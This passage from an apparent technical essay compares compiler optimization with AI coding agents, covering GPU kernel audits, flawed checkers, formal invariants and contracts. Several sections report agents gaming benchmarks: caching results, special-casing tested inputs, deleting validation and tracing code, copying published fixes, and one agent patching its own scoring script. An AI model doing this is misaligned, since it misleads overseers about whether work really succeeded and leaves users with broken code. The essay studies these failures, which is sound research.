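The larger figure of 62.1% also includes failures that depend on a tolerance. When the inputs were more varied, such as very large or very small numbers, 608 kernels gave wrong values. Another 352 failed to keep a running total at full precision when their inputs had only 16 bits. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant bits, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A kernel that adds 3,000 ones this way returns 2,048.

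### Whether anybody asked for NaN

One could object that the kernels' authors never promised to handle NaN, and that a kernel that works on every ordinary number may be all anybody wanted. Dropping the NaN and infinity check lowers the smaller figure sharply, from 39.5% to 8.7% (229 kernels), and the larger figure less, from 62.1% to 42.9%.

Shah and Shrestha reply that the reference defines the contract. Each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a specific PyTorch module. If the module passes NaN on and the replacement returns an ordinary number, the behavior has changed, even if the new behavior is arguably better.

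They also have a practical reason for wanting kernels to preserve NaN. While developing their own kernels, they twice had errors that produced infinite or invalid numbers. In one case, a quantity that should have shrunk kept growing, and a NaN appeared around step 250 of a training run. They noticed the error because their kernels passed the NaN on. A kernel that returned 0 instead would have let training continue with useless numbers.

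Ye and colleagues' equality rule rests on the same idea and has the same weakness as the reply. Both show that the replacement differs from the original, but not that the difference affects any caller. The difference could harm a model in training, but it may never matter to a program that checks its data beforehand. The 39.5% is therefore a good estimate of how many kernels in this collection changed or lost some behavior of the reference, but a poor estimate of how many would harm a user.

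The audit also doesn't give a failure rate for coding agents in general, since most of its evidence comes from one collection. In a second collection, from the company Sakana AI, Shah and Shrestha counted 43 failures among 213 kernels (20.2%), excluding failures due to numerical precision. Nearly all of the 43 failed on new input sizes, and only one returned a wrong value on varied inputs.

### A test that never changes the size

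Whether a kernel must handle new input sizes is as debatable as whether it must handle NaN. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) shows how a failure on new sizes can go unnoticed. One of the kernels computes softmax, which replaces each number *x* in a row with e^*x* and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to 1.

A softmax kernel often processes a row in blocks of fixed size and fills any unused places. If the row is 0, 0, 0, each e^0 is 1, so the correct output is 1/3 for each entry. If the block has four places, the kernel should fill the unused one with minus infinity, because e^−∞ adds 0 to the total. If it fills that place with 0 instead, the total is 4 and each output is 1/4. The result is still correct when the row fills the block exactly.

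Sarkar planted mistakes that language models are known to make in nine kernels. The standard check passed all nine, while a check with varied sizes and more exact comparisons caught them all and passed 15 correct kernels. One of the nine, a faulty softmax, failed in 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases but in none of 10 cases that used only regular sizes. Because the mistakes were planted, the experiment shows blind spots in the standard check but not how often models make these mistakes in practice.

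Researchers disagree about whether the contract should cover sizes other than the one tested. Shah and Shrestha count a kernel as defective if it works at the tested size but fails at another, as 420 did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, deliberately keep the size fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal and legitimate way to make it faster. Both positions are reasonable. A service that always processes images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a kernel that handles only that size, but a general-purpose library needs one that handles others too. The PyTorch reference works at many sizes and doesn't specify which ones a caller will use.

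### When the checkers are wrong

A stricter checker is useful only if its results are correct. Shah and Shrestha compared theirs with the standard test and found 1,487 kernels that only the standard test accepted and 14 that only theirs accepted. A checker that was merely stricter would also produce such a lopsided result, contrary to what they argue, because every kernel that passes a stricter test also passes a looser one.

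Their manual review is better evidence. They traced 31 disputed kernels and concluded that 16 were definitely broken, 8 had real errors whose importance depended on the tolerance, and 7 were outside the scope of the test. The verifier also found a missing input check in one of their own kernels. The calculation makes no sense for mismatched inputs, so they added the check to both the kernel and the reference program, which changed the specification.

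*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six checkers, called validators in the paper, on 716 candidate kernels, including some built as test cases. Its audit checks whether each candidate's results are right, whether the kernel does the required work itself instead of passing it to a forbidden library, and whether the reported time covers all the work. The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and left 147 undecided.

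The validators made both kinds of error:

| | Range across the six validators |
|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances, as a share of accepted candidates that the audit could decide | 51.7% to 66.9% |
| Wrong rejections, as a share of the 172 candidates that the audit passed | 5.2% to 12.2% (9 to 21 candidates) |

The failures in the first row are mostly forbidden library use, which the audit found in 313 candidates overall, compared with wrong results in 118. In the two main collections, 51.9% to 67.5% of the accepted and decided candidates broke the rule about libraries, while 4.0% to 10.1% had wrong results.

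Comparing outputs can't detect a forbidden library call, because the library returns the right answer. Whether the call matters depends on the task. If the task is to write a new matrix multiplication, calling an existing one defeats the purpose, but using a library to add a constant afterwards may be fine. The same addition routine would not be allowed if the task were to write a new addition kernel.

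The original instructions for the two main collections did not forbid all use of libraries for the central calculation. Li and colleagues added that restriction for the study. In one handwritten kernel, library calls took up 99.6% of the GPU time. All six validators accepted the kernel, but it failed the audit. Two human reviewers considered it clean because its description disclosed that it left the matrix multiplications unchanged.

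These reviewers judged a sample of 120 candidates without seeing the audit's verdicts. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole set, the audit failed about 96% of the decided candidates that people considered defective, but passed only about 63% of those they considered clean. Some of the difference comes from the stricter rule about libraries. The reviewers disagreed on 29 of the 120 candidates, and a third person decided those cases. By human judgment, the validators' rate of wrong acceptances on the main collections was 44.2% to 51.6%, lower than the audit's figures but still about half.

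A checker can accept fewer bad kernels by leaving some candidates undecided. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used each of six validators to try to choose one kernel per task for 232 tasks. The validators found a kernel for 40.1% to 90.5% of the tasks, and human reviewers rejected 15.1% to 40.5% of the chosen kernels. When the researchers used their own audit, at most two of the chosen kernels were unacceptable, but it found a kernel for only 62 tasks (26.7%). It had too little evidence to decide on most of the candidates.

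Sometimes the task is flawed. Zhang and colleagues excluded three problems from KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, because the result of the reference calculation is always zero. An optimizing compiler that proved this could correctly replace the whole calculation with a constant. A language model that returns zero for such a task may therefore be optimizing well or avoiding the work.

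### Higher scores without better programs

Shetty and Jain (2025) built HackDetector to look for reward hacking in GSO. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the human expert's change, the agent's change and a description of what separates a real improvement from gaming the benchmark. GPT-5 judges each change several times, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. The researchers tuned the system by checking hundreds of its findings by hand.

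A November 2025 report on the GSO benchmark found that about 30% of attempts by recent frontier models were reward hacks. The correctness tests caught some, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, that share reached 30%. The hacks included storing results, writing code that suited only the tested inputs, and deleting features. GSO counts an attempt as successful only if it reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup, and many of the cruder hacks did not.

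*KernelBench-Verified* found in 2026 that measured gains can also be illusory without any hacking. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on KernelBench and kept the fastest correct kernel from five attempts at each problem. By the usual measure, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. To correct this measure, the researchers turned on a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication by rounding slightly more coarsely, and added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs. GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch.

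Most of the drop came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch, which alone affected 21.2% of the problems. The hidden tests alone affected 11.6%, and both affected 2.4%. Some kernels failed the hidden tests because they skipped calculations that the ordinary test inputs did not require. Others had numerical errors, such as an unstable formula for variance. In a number format for which PyTorch was already using its fast hardware, GPT-5.5's kernels for the middle difficulty level were still 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's.

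The rates of reward hacking in these studies are very different, but so are the definitions:

| Study | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Shetty and Jain | Attempts that GPT-5 judged to be gaming the benchmark | About 30% of attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Remaining shortcuts among kernels that were still fast after both corrections | 4 of 453 kernels |
| Wang and colleagues | Forbidden code or libraries and interference with the measurement | None in 1,080 runs |

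The second study had already removed the kernels that failed its hidden tests, and the third checked automatically for a fixed list of violations. The table therefore can't establish that newer models hack less. In the October 2026 benchmark of whole systems, agents still removed parts of the program to save time, including code that validates data and code that traces requests so operators can find problems. Qwen and DeepSeek models did this more than others.

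### Mistakes and tricks

An agent that misunderstands what a program must do and an agent that games a test can produce the same code. Li and colleagues state that their labels concern compliance with a policy, not intent. HackDetector is meant to judge intent, but GPT-5 has to infer it from the finished change.

A defect that doesn't raise the agent's score is more likely to be an honest mistake about unstated semantics. `relu_b` loses the NaN, but it does one comparison, just as `relu_a` does, so the agent gains nothing from the defect. The crash at the edge of the image is probably an honest mistake too, since it earned no score. The cause of the faulty subnet masks is less clear, but the agent had made a real improvement and got nearly every case right.

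When the defect raises the score, both explanations remain possible. The kernel that returned the same memory on every call was faster because of that defect. A programmer might reuse memory in good faith to save the time needed to reserve it again, without considering that a caller might keep two results. Similarly, an agent told to make a system faster might regard request tracing as overhead. Removing it breaks a known rule if the instructions require tracing; otherwise, its importance to the operators is unstated semantics.

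Storing expected answers for particular test inputs is different, because no reasonable reading of the task would call for it. But most published counts combine such cases with less obvious ones, and separating them requires examining each change and the instructions behind it.

The two AI judges in Zhang and colleagues' audit agreed on six suspicious kernels, and a manual review cleared two of them. For the other four problems, the researchers had models write new kernels without seeing the test inputs and sizes. The hacks disappeared, so they evidently depended on knowing the test. Even so, a model that sees only positive numbers in the example inputs might assume the kernel will receive only positive numbers, and the task didn't specify whether the kernel had to handle anything else.

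## How far the comparison between compilers and agents holds

A compiler optimizing that kernel would have preserved its results for negative numbers, because the reference program computes them and no rule allows the compiler to change them. The agent had the same reference program but only had to pass a test. Compiler methods can help with an agent's work only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

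### Keeping a set of behaviors fixed

Both compilers and agents try to lower a cost while a set of behaviors stays the same. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, give a formula for this that fits either one. For an original program *T* and a possible replacement *R*, the cost is

*c*(*R*; *T*) = eq(*R*; *T*) + perf(*R*; *T*)

The first term measures how far *R*'s results differ from *T*'s, and it is zero only if they agree. The second term gets smaller as *R* gets faster. The goal is the fastest *R* for which the first term is zero.

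Agents have no counterpart to a language standard, but even for compilers the standard never fully settled what "agree" means. The *Educational Undefined Behavior Technical Report*, written by a study group of the C committee (WG14), lists undefined operations that behave predictably on most platforms. Signed overflow, for example, wraps around because some machine designs have become so dominant that few programmers will ever meet an alternative. Many programmers therefore came to expect more than the standard guaranteed, as the survey by Memarian and colleagues found.

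With compilers, too, the behavior defined in the standard differed from the behavior users expected. But the two sides in the GCC dispute could argue about a published text that a committee could amend, and most projects that use agents have no such text.

The set must also stay the same from one change to the next, which is why correct compiler passes can be chained safely. By contrast, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* that agents completed 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own earlier changes instead of the developers', and 14.0 points fewer if all earlier tests also had to pass.

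### License and silence

Compilers and agents both make changes that their rules don't forbid. A compiler may replace `x + 1 > x` with `true` because C leaves signed overflow undefined. An agent may replace the loop in `unique` with a set because no test checks the order. But the C standard allows the compiler's change, while nobody told the agent that it could change the order.

In *The Analysis of Norms*, the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright treats a permission as something that an authority issues to a subject, with a certain content and for certain occasions. The `nsz` flag fits this description because a programmer uses it to permit the compiler to ignore the sign of a zero in one instruction. A missing test doesn't fit, since it has no author, addressee or content. *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* gives the example of a child who can't claim to have been permitted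 to smoke just because nobody has forbidden it.

C complicates the distinction, because its standard is sometimes silent too. Svoboda, in *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, describes a gap in C99's definition of the remainder `a % b`. If the quotient `a / b` fits into its type, the remainder must satisfy

(*a*/*b*)·*b* + *a*%*b* = *a*

When *a* is the smallest `int` and *b* is −1, the quotient is one too large to fit, so the condition fails and C99 doesn't define the remainder. The remainder is mathematically 0, but a compiler could produce anything, because the standard treats behavior it doesn't define the same as behavior it explicitly calls undefined. Keaton (2018) quotes the clause in *Implicit Undefined Behavior in C*. C11 later made this case explicitly undefined.

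In C, then, silence is a license because of a written rule that both programmers and compiler writers can read in advance. Svoboda calls this a contract in which a programmer who uses a signed type agrees that no operation on it will overflow. But people dispute how much the license covers. The committee's rationale for C gives implementers "license not to catch certain program errors", and the blog post *undefined behavior in c is a reading error* (2021) argues that compiler writers have misread a modest permission as a sweeping one.

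Test suites come with no rule about the behavior they leave untested. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examines CCC, a C compiler developed with an agent under human guidance. CCC passed 97.8% of 46 tests of individual language features but only 83.3% of 299 further tests. Nearly all the additional failures involved invalid programs, such as one that calls a two-parameter function with three arguments. GCC rejects these programs, but CCC compiled them without reporting a problem. The test suite used in CCC's development had checked only that valid programs ran correctly, though nobody had decided that the compiler could accept invalid ones.

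| Case | What somebody has written down | Is there a license? |
|---|---|---|
| `nsz` on an addition | Permission to ignore the sign of a zero in that instruction | Yes |
| Signed overflow in C | The standard calls it undefined | Yes |
| Smallest `int` % −1 in C99 | No result, but a rule that omissions count as undefined | Yes |
| Order of the results of `unique` | Code that produces a definite order, and a test that ignores it | No |

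Which compiler lessons apply to agents depends on this distinction. Under the definition of refinement, the new program may do anything on inputs for which the old one is undefined. An agent has that freedom only if somebody has granted it, for example by writing that callers pass only hashable items to `unique`. GCC's maintainers could also answer complaints by pointing out that the user's program had broken a published rule. An agent that changes the order of a list has no such defense, because the callers that relied on the order broke no rule.

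Methods for comparing two programs work even without a rule that says which changes are allowed. Once somebody has decided which results matter, a solver can check an agent's rewrite as it would a compiler's, by searching for a counterexample, an input for which those results differ from the original program's.

The lack of a test for order doesn't prohibit changing it either. If no caller uses the order, the person who asked for a faster `unique` would probably be glad to have the set version, but the agent can't infer from the missing test that no caller uses it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) described the general problem before coding agents existed. It discussed negative side effects, the harm an agent does to things that its objective leaves out.

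### A check that the optimizer can search against

A proof that covers every input and every property that matters is as good for an agent's code as for a compiler's. But most checks cover less, and when they do, it matters how the optimizer arrived at a program that passes.

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts at a hard task are correct, and another 2% are wrong but pass the check. If the agent gets one attempt at each of 100 such tasks, the check will accept about two wrong programs. If the agent can make independent attempts until one passes, the check will eventually accept a program for every task, and about 67 of the 100 will be wrong. The number of wrong programs rises even though the check is no worse than before and the agent has not tried to cheat.

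A compiler pass normally makes the rewrite that its developers programmed, and doesn't keep trying variations until the validator accepts one. The developers do select for rewrites that pass validation, but slowly, by fixing the errors that a tool reports.

The closest thing to an agent among compiler tools is a superoptimizer, which searches for the fastest program equivalent to a given one instead of applying a fixed list of rewrites. Schkufza and colleagues built one called STOKE for short pieces of machine code without loops:

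1. STOKE runs the original code on 32 random inputs and records the results.
2. It changes a candidate program at random, for instance by replacing an instruction or swapping two of them.
3. It counts the bits in which the candidate's results differ from the recorded ones. When it is also searching for speed, it adds an estimate of the running time. It keeps every change that lowers the total cost and some that raise it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
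4. When a candidate gives the right results on all the tests, an SMT solver looks for an input on which it differs from the original. If the solver finds one, that input becomes a new test and the search continues.

STOKE uses tests because they are fast. It could run almost 500,000 tests per second, but far fewer than 100 solver checks in the same time. According to the researchers, only a few failed checks were needed to produce a set of tests that predicted the solver's results well.

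STOKE found a faster version of a multiplication routine from the cryptographic library OpenSSL. The new version used a single wider multiplication where GCC's code used four, and it ran 1.6 times as fast. A solver confirmed that it was equivalent to the original.

STOKE's search could also be drawn toward wrong programs. One task was to round a number up to the next power of two. For 5 the answer is 8, or 1000 in binary. A program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong on each test, so it scores almost as well as a correct program, but small changes to it don't produce one. Starting from random instructions, STOKE failed on this task and two similar ones. But it never accepted the constant 0, because a candidate with even one wrong bit doesn't reach the solver. STOKE could still improve the original code step by step.

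This protection depends on the solver's model of the machine. To keep the checks fast, the researchers had the solver treat 64-bit multiplication as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs. This can make the solver reject correct rewrites, such as replacing *x*·2 with *x* + *x*, but not accept incorrect ones. They also assumed that programs refer to the stack only by fixed distances from the stack pointer. If a candidate reached the stack in some other way, the solver might accept it even if it were incorrect. A search through a huge number of random programs is more likely to violate such an assumption than a pass written by someone who follows the usual conventions.

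STOKE's speed estimate was also imperfect, because it only added up the typical delays of the instructions. STOKE therefore finished by timing the best candidates on a real processor and choosing the fastest.

### What agents selected by a score produce

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, measured what happens when agents search against a weaker check. Zhao, Srikanth and two colleagues gave three models 43 GPU kernels to speed up and 10 programming-contest problems to solve, such as scheduling and packing. In each run, an agent made 100 rounds of edits and could see a score after each one. For a kernel, the score was its speed when run alone. The researchers then measured whether the kernel sped up training in a complete program that trains a model, but the agent never saw that result.

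An attempt counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one didn't. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel attempts and 46.8% of the contest attempts, and it became more common as the search went on. For kernels, the gap between the success rates on the visible and hidden measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The study defines hacking broadly. It would include a kernel that might run twice as fast but not make training measurably faster because training spends little time in it. Some of the growth may also come from kernels that had no room for real improvement, where further steps could raise only the visible score. The figures are better evidence that a score becomes less trustworthy the longer an agent searches against it than of how often agents cheat.

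Asking the agent to review its own work did not reliably reduce hacking. When the model checked its history for signs of hacking after each improvement, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on contest problems.

Training can strengthen the same tendency, because it changes the model to favor whatever earned the reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of repairing it themselves. This passed the tests, so training would have reinforced it.

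Some of the same researchers later tried selecting agents by a score that those agents couldn't see. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls another, including its search method and prompts. They kept a rewrite only if the second agent's solutions did better on hidden data, and accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites over eight days. On kernel tasks not used in the selection, the reward hacking rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that human engineers had developed.

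The kernel test had only 38 cases, so the difference between 32% and 39% is about three cases. The researchers could not tell which rewrites had caused the drop. The final agent also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The patch was sensible, but the script was no longer an independent check because the agent could edit it.

### What an agent can read and ask

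Unlike a compiler, an agent can read the comments, the callers and the project's history, and it can ask somebody what a function is for. So it could in principle preserve behavior that no standard protects. For example, it could keep code that erases a password if a comment explains why the code is there.

*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) reports how well an agent read a real system, shopping mall management software that has been in use for over two decades. Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.6, translated 12 of the system's features from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The agent had the complete old code for each feature but got no human feedback while it worked. Alves, who maintains the system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code and checked whether the new code preserved each one.

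The agent preserved 70% of the features overall, including 92% of the simple ones, 81% of those of medium complexity and 47% of the most complex. Only six of the 100 failures were incorrect implementations. In the other 94, something was missing altogether.

The agent tended to keep explicit rules, such as checks written as separate steps in the main logic classes. It often lost implicit ones, which were hidden in the code for a form, an optional parameter or a setting. The feature for managing brands had only six rules, and the agent left out one of them, the condition `IdMarca > 0`, which filters out invalid records in the code that loads the list of brands. In the feature for purchase requests, the old program emailed the people who had to approve a large purchase, and the request stayed pending until they acted. The new program saved the request but never sent the email.

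A compiler would have preserved the condition even if no one had recognized it as a business rule, because a compiler translates every condition that can affect the result. An agent that reads for meaning can overlook a line that seems unimportant. In this case, understanding the program was no substitute for the compiler's thoroughness, though the evidence covers only one system and one run per feature. A second engineer agreed with Alves on 149 of the 160 business rules, so the result doesn't depend much on one person's judgment.

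The agent worked without feedback, so the study doesn't show what the agent could have learned by asking. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests this for new software, and its instructions to agents include the useful principle that existing behavior is "evidence, not proof" of what the client wants. An agent that followed this principle would neither discard the order of `unique` nor assume that it must stay.

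Agents first have to notice that there is something to ask. According to *CONTRA* (2026), methods that leave this decision to the model often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks about differences in what they do. For `unique`, one version might return `[3, 1, 2]` and another `[1, 2, 3]`, so ClarifyGPT would ask whether the order matters. This is differential testing used to find gaps in the instructions instead of errors in the code. It produces many unnecessary questions, since programs can differ in ways that don't matter. CONTRA is designed to filter these out, and with a limit of five questions it did better than the earlier methods with all four models tested.

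Even a well-chosen question can only reveal what the person answering knows. The maintainer of `unique` may say that the order doesn't matter without knowing that a web page in another repository depends on it.

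## How to state the invariants an agent must keep

Suppose the maintainer of `unique` answers that the order matters. That could mean that the items must stay in the order they first appeared, that they must be sorted, or only that two runs must give the same order. An invariant is a property that every new version of the code must keep, and an agent can keep it reliably only if it is stated exactly enough to settle such cases.

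### The parts of a statement

A usable statement has five parts. Take a function `average`, which computes the mean of a list of temperature readings for a chart on a web page:

| Part | Meaning | For `average` |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | The people or code relying on the function | The chart |
| Observations | What the observer can notice and needs | The returned number, but not the running time |
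| Relation | How new observations must compare with old ones | They differ by at most 0.001 degrees |
| Inputs | Where the relation must hold | Lists of 1 to 100,000 readings |
| Licenses | What somebody has explicitly allowed | The chart's owner accepts any result if a reading is NaN |

The agent has to fill in any missing part. Without the row on inputs, for instance, it would have to decide whether anyone relies on the error that `average` raises for an empty list.

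Mathematically, a license either widens the set of results the new code may return or excludes some inputs from consideration. It should still have its own entry so that later readers know who granted it. A license also differs from a tolerance. The flag `reassoc` lets a compiler add the readings in any order, however much that changes the total, while a tolerance of 0.001 degrees allows any method that keeps the change within that limit.

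### Equality, refinement and closeness

Let *f* be the old function, *f*′ the new one and *D* the set of inputs covered, and let obs(*y*) be the part of a result *y* that the observer needs. The strictest of the three usual relations is equality:

obs(*f*′(*x*)) = obs(*f*(*x*)) for every *x* in *D*.

Refinement, the relation that compilers follow, matters when the old function has several possible behaviors:

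Beh(*f*′, *x*) ⊆ Beh(*f*, *x*) for every *x* in *D*.

For numbers that rounding may change, the relation is closeness, with an absolute tolerance *a* and a relative tolerance *r*:

|*f*′(*x*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *a* + *r*·|*f*(*x*)| for every *x* in *D*.

For `unique`, refinement gives an agent no more freedom than equality until somebody permits other results. If the maintainer allows any order, the permitted results grow from one list to all orderings of that list. For `[3, 1, 3, 2]`, there are six, including the `[1, 2, 3]` that the set version returns.

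The maintainer has to keep that license on record after the change. Suppose the project adopts the set version, and the next agent takes that code as its reference program. If its output must equal the reference program's, the agent will have to reproduce whatever order the set happened to produce, even though nobody wanted that order.

Closeness has a similar problem because, unlike the other two relations, it can be lost over a series of changes that each preserve it. If ten agents in a row each shift the average by 0.001 degrees in the same direction, every change is within the tolerance but the result is off by 0.01 degrees. Each new version therefore has to stay close to the original, not just to its predecessor.

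Ye and colleagues cover all such cases with a general relation, *R*(*f*(*x*), *f*′(*x*)). They warn that a loose *R* lets a rewrite drop behavior that callers rely on, and recommend deriving *R* from what callers observe.

### The old program as the specification

Using the existing program as the specification is older than coding agents. Strichman and Godlin, in *Regression Verification*, argued that nobody can expect programmers to specify large programs formally, since describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it. They noticed that industry avoided the problem with regression testing, which runs the new version on the old inputs and compares the output with what the earlier version produced. They proposed to do the same by proof:

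1. The user lists pairs of expressions, one from each version, that must always have equal values. The simplest choice is the programs' outputs.
2. The tool merges the two versions into one program and searches for an input on which a pair differs.
3. If it finds one, the user decides whether the difference is a bug or an intended change.

If a function is the same in both versions, the tool can often avoid looking inside it and just assume that equal inputs, including any global variables the function reads, give equal results. The aim was to make the work depend on the size of the change rather than the size of the program.

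Godlin and Strichman's *Regression verification* gives three reasons why proving two similar programs equivalent should be easier than proving one program correct. Nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and the tool can find loop invariants automatically in most practical cases.

For an agent that optimizes code, the biggest advantage of checking the new version against the original is that nobody has to write a specification. The check is harder to use when someone wants the behavior to change. Strichman and Godlin noted that one deliberate change can produce an exponential number of counterexamples, far too many for a user to approve one by one. They planned to let users describe the allowed changes symbolically, which amounts to writing part of a specification.

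### Bugs that equality preserves

Equality also preserves the old program's mistakes. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use an example like this one, which should trim a box by 2 in both directions:

```c
void shrink(const box *b, box *out) {
    out->w = b->w - 2;
    out->h = b->h;          /* forgets to subtract 2 */
}
```

For a box 10 wide and 6 high, the old version gives 8 by 6 and the corrected one 8 by 4. An equality check would reject the correction. Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three relations between an old version *f*₁ and a new version *f*₂:

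- **Full equivalence:** they terminate on the same inputs and return the same results, including wrong ones.
- **Partial equivalence:** they agree on every input on which *f*₁ terminates.
- **Conditional equivalence:** they agree on every input on which *f*₁ already has a stated property φ. Where *f*₁ lacks it, *f*₂ may differ.

Telling an agent to keep code "equivalent" is therefore not a complete instruction, and even this list of meanings is short. Strichman defined six notions of input/output equivalence in a talk titled *Regression Verification*.

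The tool by Charalambous and colleagues also accounts for the observer. Suppose `shrink` has one caller, which reads only the width. The contract then requires the new width to be the old width minus 2 and leaves the height open. The tool first proves that the old `shrink` satisfies this contract. It then checks the new `shrink` against the contract rather than the old code, compares only the width, and finds no difference.

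Correcting a bug that no listed caller depends on is sound as long as the list is complete. Suppose a function returns a height that is 2 too large, and a caller missing from the list already subtracts 2 to compensate. If an agent corrects the function, 2 is subtracted twice. An agent that finds a bug while optimizing should therefore keep the bug and report it, so that a reviewer can check that the faster version returns the same results as the original and judge the correction separately.

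### Checking an assumption or trusting it

Many optimizations need a precondition. Let *P* be one that a program can test, and *g* a fast function that equals *f* whenever *P* holds. Ye and colleagues describe a guarded replacement *h*:

*h*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) if *P*(*x*), and *f*(*x*) otherwise.

To prove that *h* equals *f* everywhere, the agent only has to prove that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) whenever *P*(*x*) holds, because *h*(*x*) is defined as *g*(*x*) in that case and *f*(*x*) otherwise.

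A guarded version of `unique`, with the old loop renamed `unique_old`, could look like this:

```python
def unique(items):
    if type(items) is list and all(type(x) in (int, str) for x in items):
        return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
    return unique_old(items)
```

Whole numbers and strings are always hashable, and equal ones have equal hashes, so the dictionary finds the same duplicates as the loop. The old code handles lists that contain anything else.

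The first half of the condition, `type(items) is list`, is needed because the old loop also accepts a generator, a Python object that produces its items one at a time and only once. Without it, the guard would use up a generator's items while checking their types. If they were all numbers, `dict.fromkeys` would then have nothing left to read, and the function would return an empty list.

The guard adds one pass through the list, which is small compared with the loop's millions of comparisons. In other cases a guard cancels the gain. For example, binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 20 steps for a million items, but checking that the list is sorted takes about a million.

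The alternative is to use *g* alone and rely on the callers to guarantee *P*. Ye and colleagues point out that the same proof then covers every input that satisfies *P*. But it covers no other inputs, and callers may change in ways that break *P*. If a caller passes the unsorted list `[5, 9, 2]` to a binary search for 2, the search checks 9, moves left to 5, and reports that 2 is missing.

A program may give wrong results without anyone noticing if an unchecked assumption fails, whereas it only runs slowly if a checked one does. The compiler flag `nnan` is an unchecked assumption, but the programmer has at least accepted the risk in writing. An agent should add an unchecked assumption only when someone has accepted the risk in a similar way. It can often keep the check instead by moving it to where it adds little running time, such as the code that builds the list.

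### A contract for a GPU kernel

The audit of 2,638 GPU kernels drew its checks from a list of contract types in *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026). The paper proposes a contract format that machine-learning engineers can read and write without a proof assistant. Each contract has eight parts. The table shows them for a contract that covers attention, an operation in language models that computes weighted averages using weights from softmax. FlashAttention-3 is a fast implementation of attention.

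| Part | Content of the contract `C-FA3-NUM` |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `FA3` for FlashAttention-3, `NUM` for numerical accuracy |
| Scope | Attention computed in a single kernel |
| Precondition | Finite inputs in an 8-bit or a 16-bit number format, in arrays of stated shapes |
| Postcondition | Every output number is close to the reference result |
| Tolerance | A relative error of 0.005 for the 8-bit format and 0.001 for the 16-bit one |
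| Reference | The same calculation with 32-bit numbers, a stated softmax method and a stated order of addition |
| Measurement | 1,024 random inputs per configuration; the largest relative error must be below the tolerance |
| Violation | An error above the tolerance on more than 1% of samples |

The last two rows are inconsistent because a kernel that exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of samples neither passes nor counts as a violation. The tolerance is also purely relative, so if the correct output is exactly 0, any nonzero result fails, however small. The formula for closeness avoids this with its absolute term *a*.

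Veit argues that a tolerance should follow from the number format, the sensitivity of the calculation and the accuracy that later steps need. Copying the measured error of an existing kernel would be circular, because any less accurate kernel would fail by definition. This is good advice, but the example does not apply it convincingly. Veit gives the 8-bit format's rounding unit as 0.0625, more than twelve times the tolerance, and shows no calculation connecting the two.

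None of the eight parts identifies the observer, meaning whoever relies on the kernel's accuracy. The tolerance only implies that one exists, so a later engineer can't tell whether 0.005 protects a training run or is just a cautious guess.

The format handles licenses well. For indexes outside an array, one contract type requires the author to choose among four policies: raise an error, use the nearest valid index, return zero, or declare the behavior undefined. Veit reports about 1,700 cases in which an AMD processor returned a value without any documented policy, while NVIDIA and Intel processors raised an error. Another contract type requires a policy for NaN, which can pass through the kernel, be masked in a documented way, or cause an error. A declared NaN policy for the audited kernels would have settled whether `relu_b` may turn NaN into zero.

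Veit also requires each contract's author to test it with a correct program, one that fails obviously, and one that passes ordinary tests but breaks the contract. If the contract's measurement accepts the third program, either the contract or the measurement is too weak. For `unique`, `list(set(items))` is a natural third program, and the project's existing test accepts it.

The evidence for Kernel Contracts is still limited. Veit used them to describe three known incidents, but did not test whether agents write better kernels when given them. Veit also timed one method of checking a matrix product *C* = *AB* without recomputing it. The method picks a random vector *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which takes far fewer multiplications. With ten such vectors and 32-bit matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, the check took about 0.5% to 0.6% as long as the multiplication on two server GPUs.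 When a single number was wrong, the check caught every error of at least 1.5 times its detection threshold and none at half the threshold or below.

Combining contracts is an open problem. Two kernels may each satisfy their own contract while a program that runs them in sequence satisfies neither, because the second kernel can amplify the first one's rounding error.

### A contract about files

A much simpler kind of contract tells an agent which files it may change. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, call this a Boundary Contract. It gives each relevant file one or more of four roles:

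- **Editable:** the agent may change it.
- **Inspect-only:** the agent may read it for information but should leave it as it is.
- **Required:** the task is not complete without it. A regression test can be required even if the request doesn't mention it.
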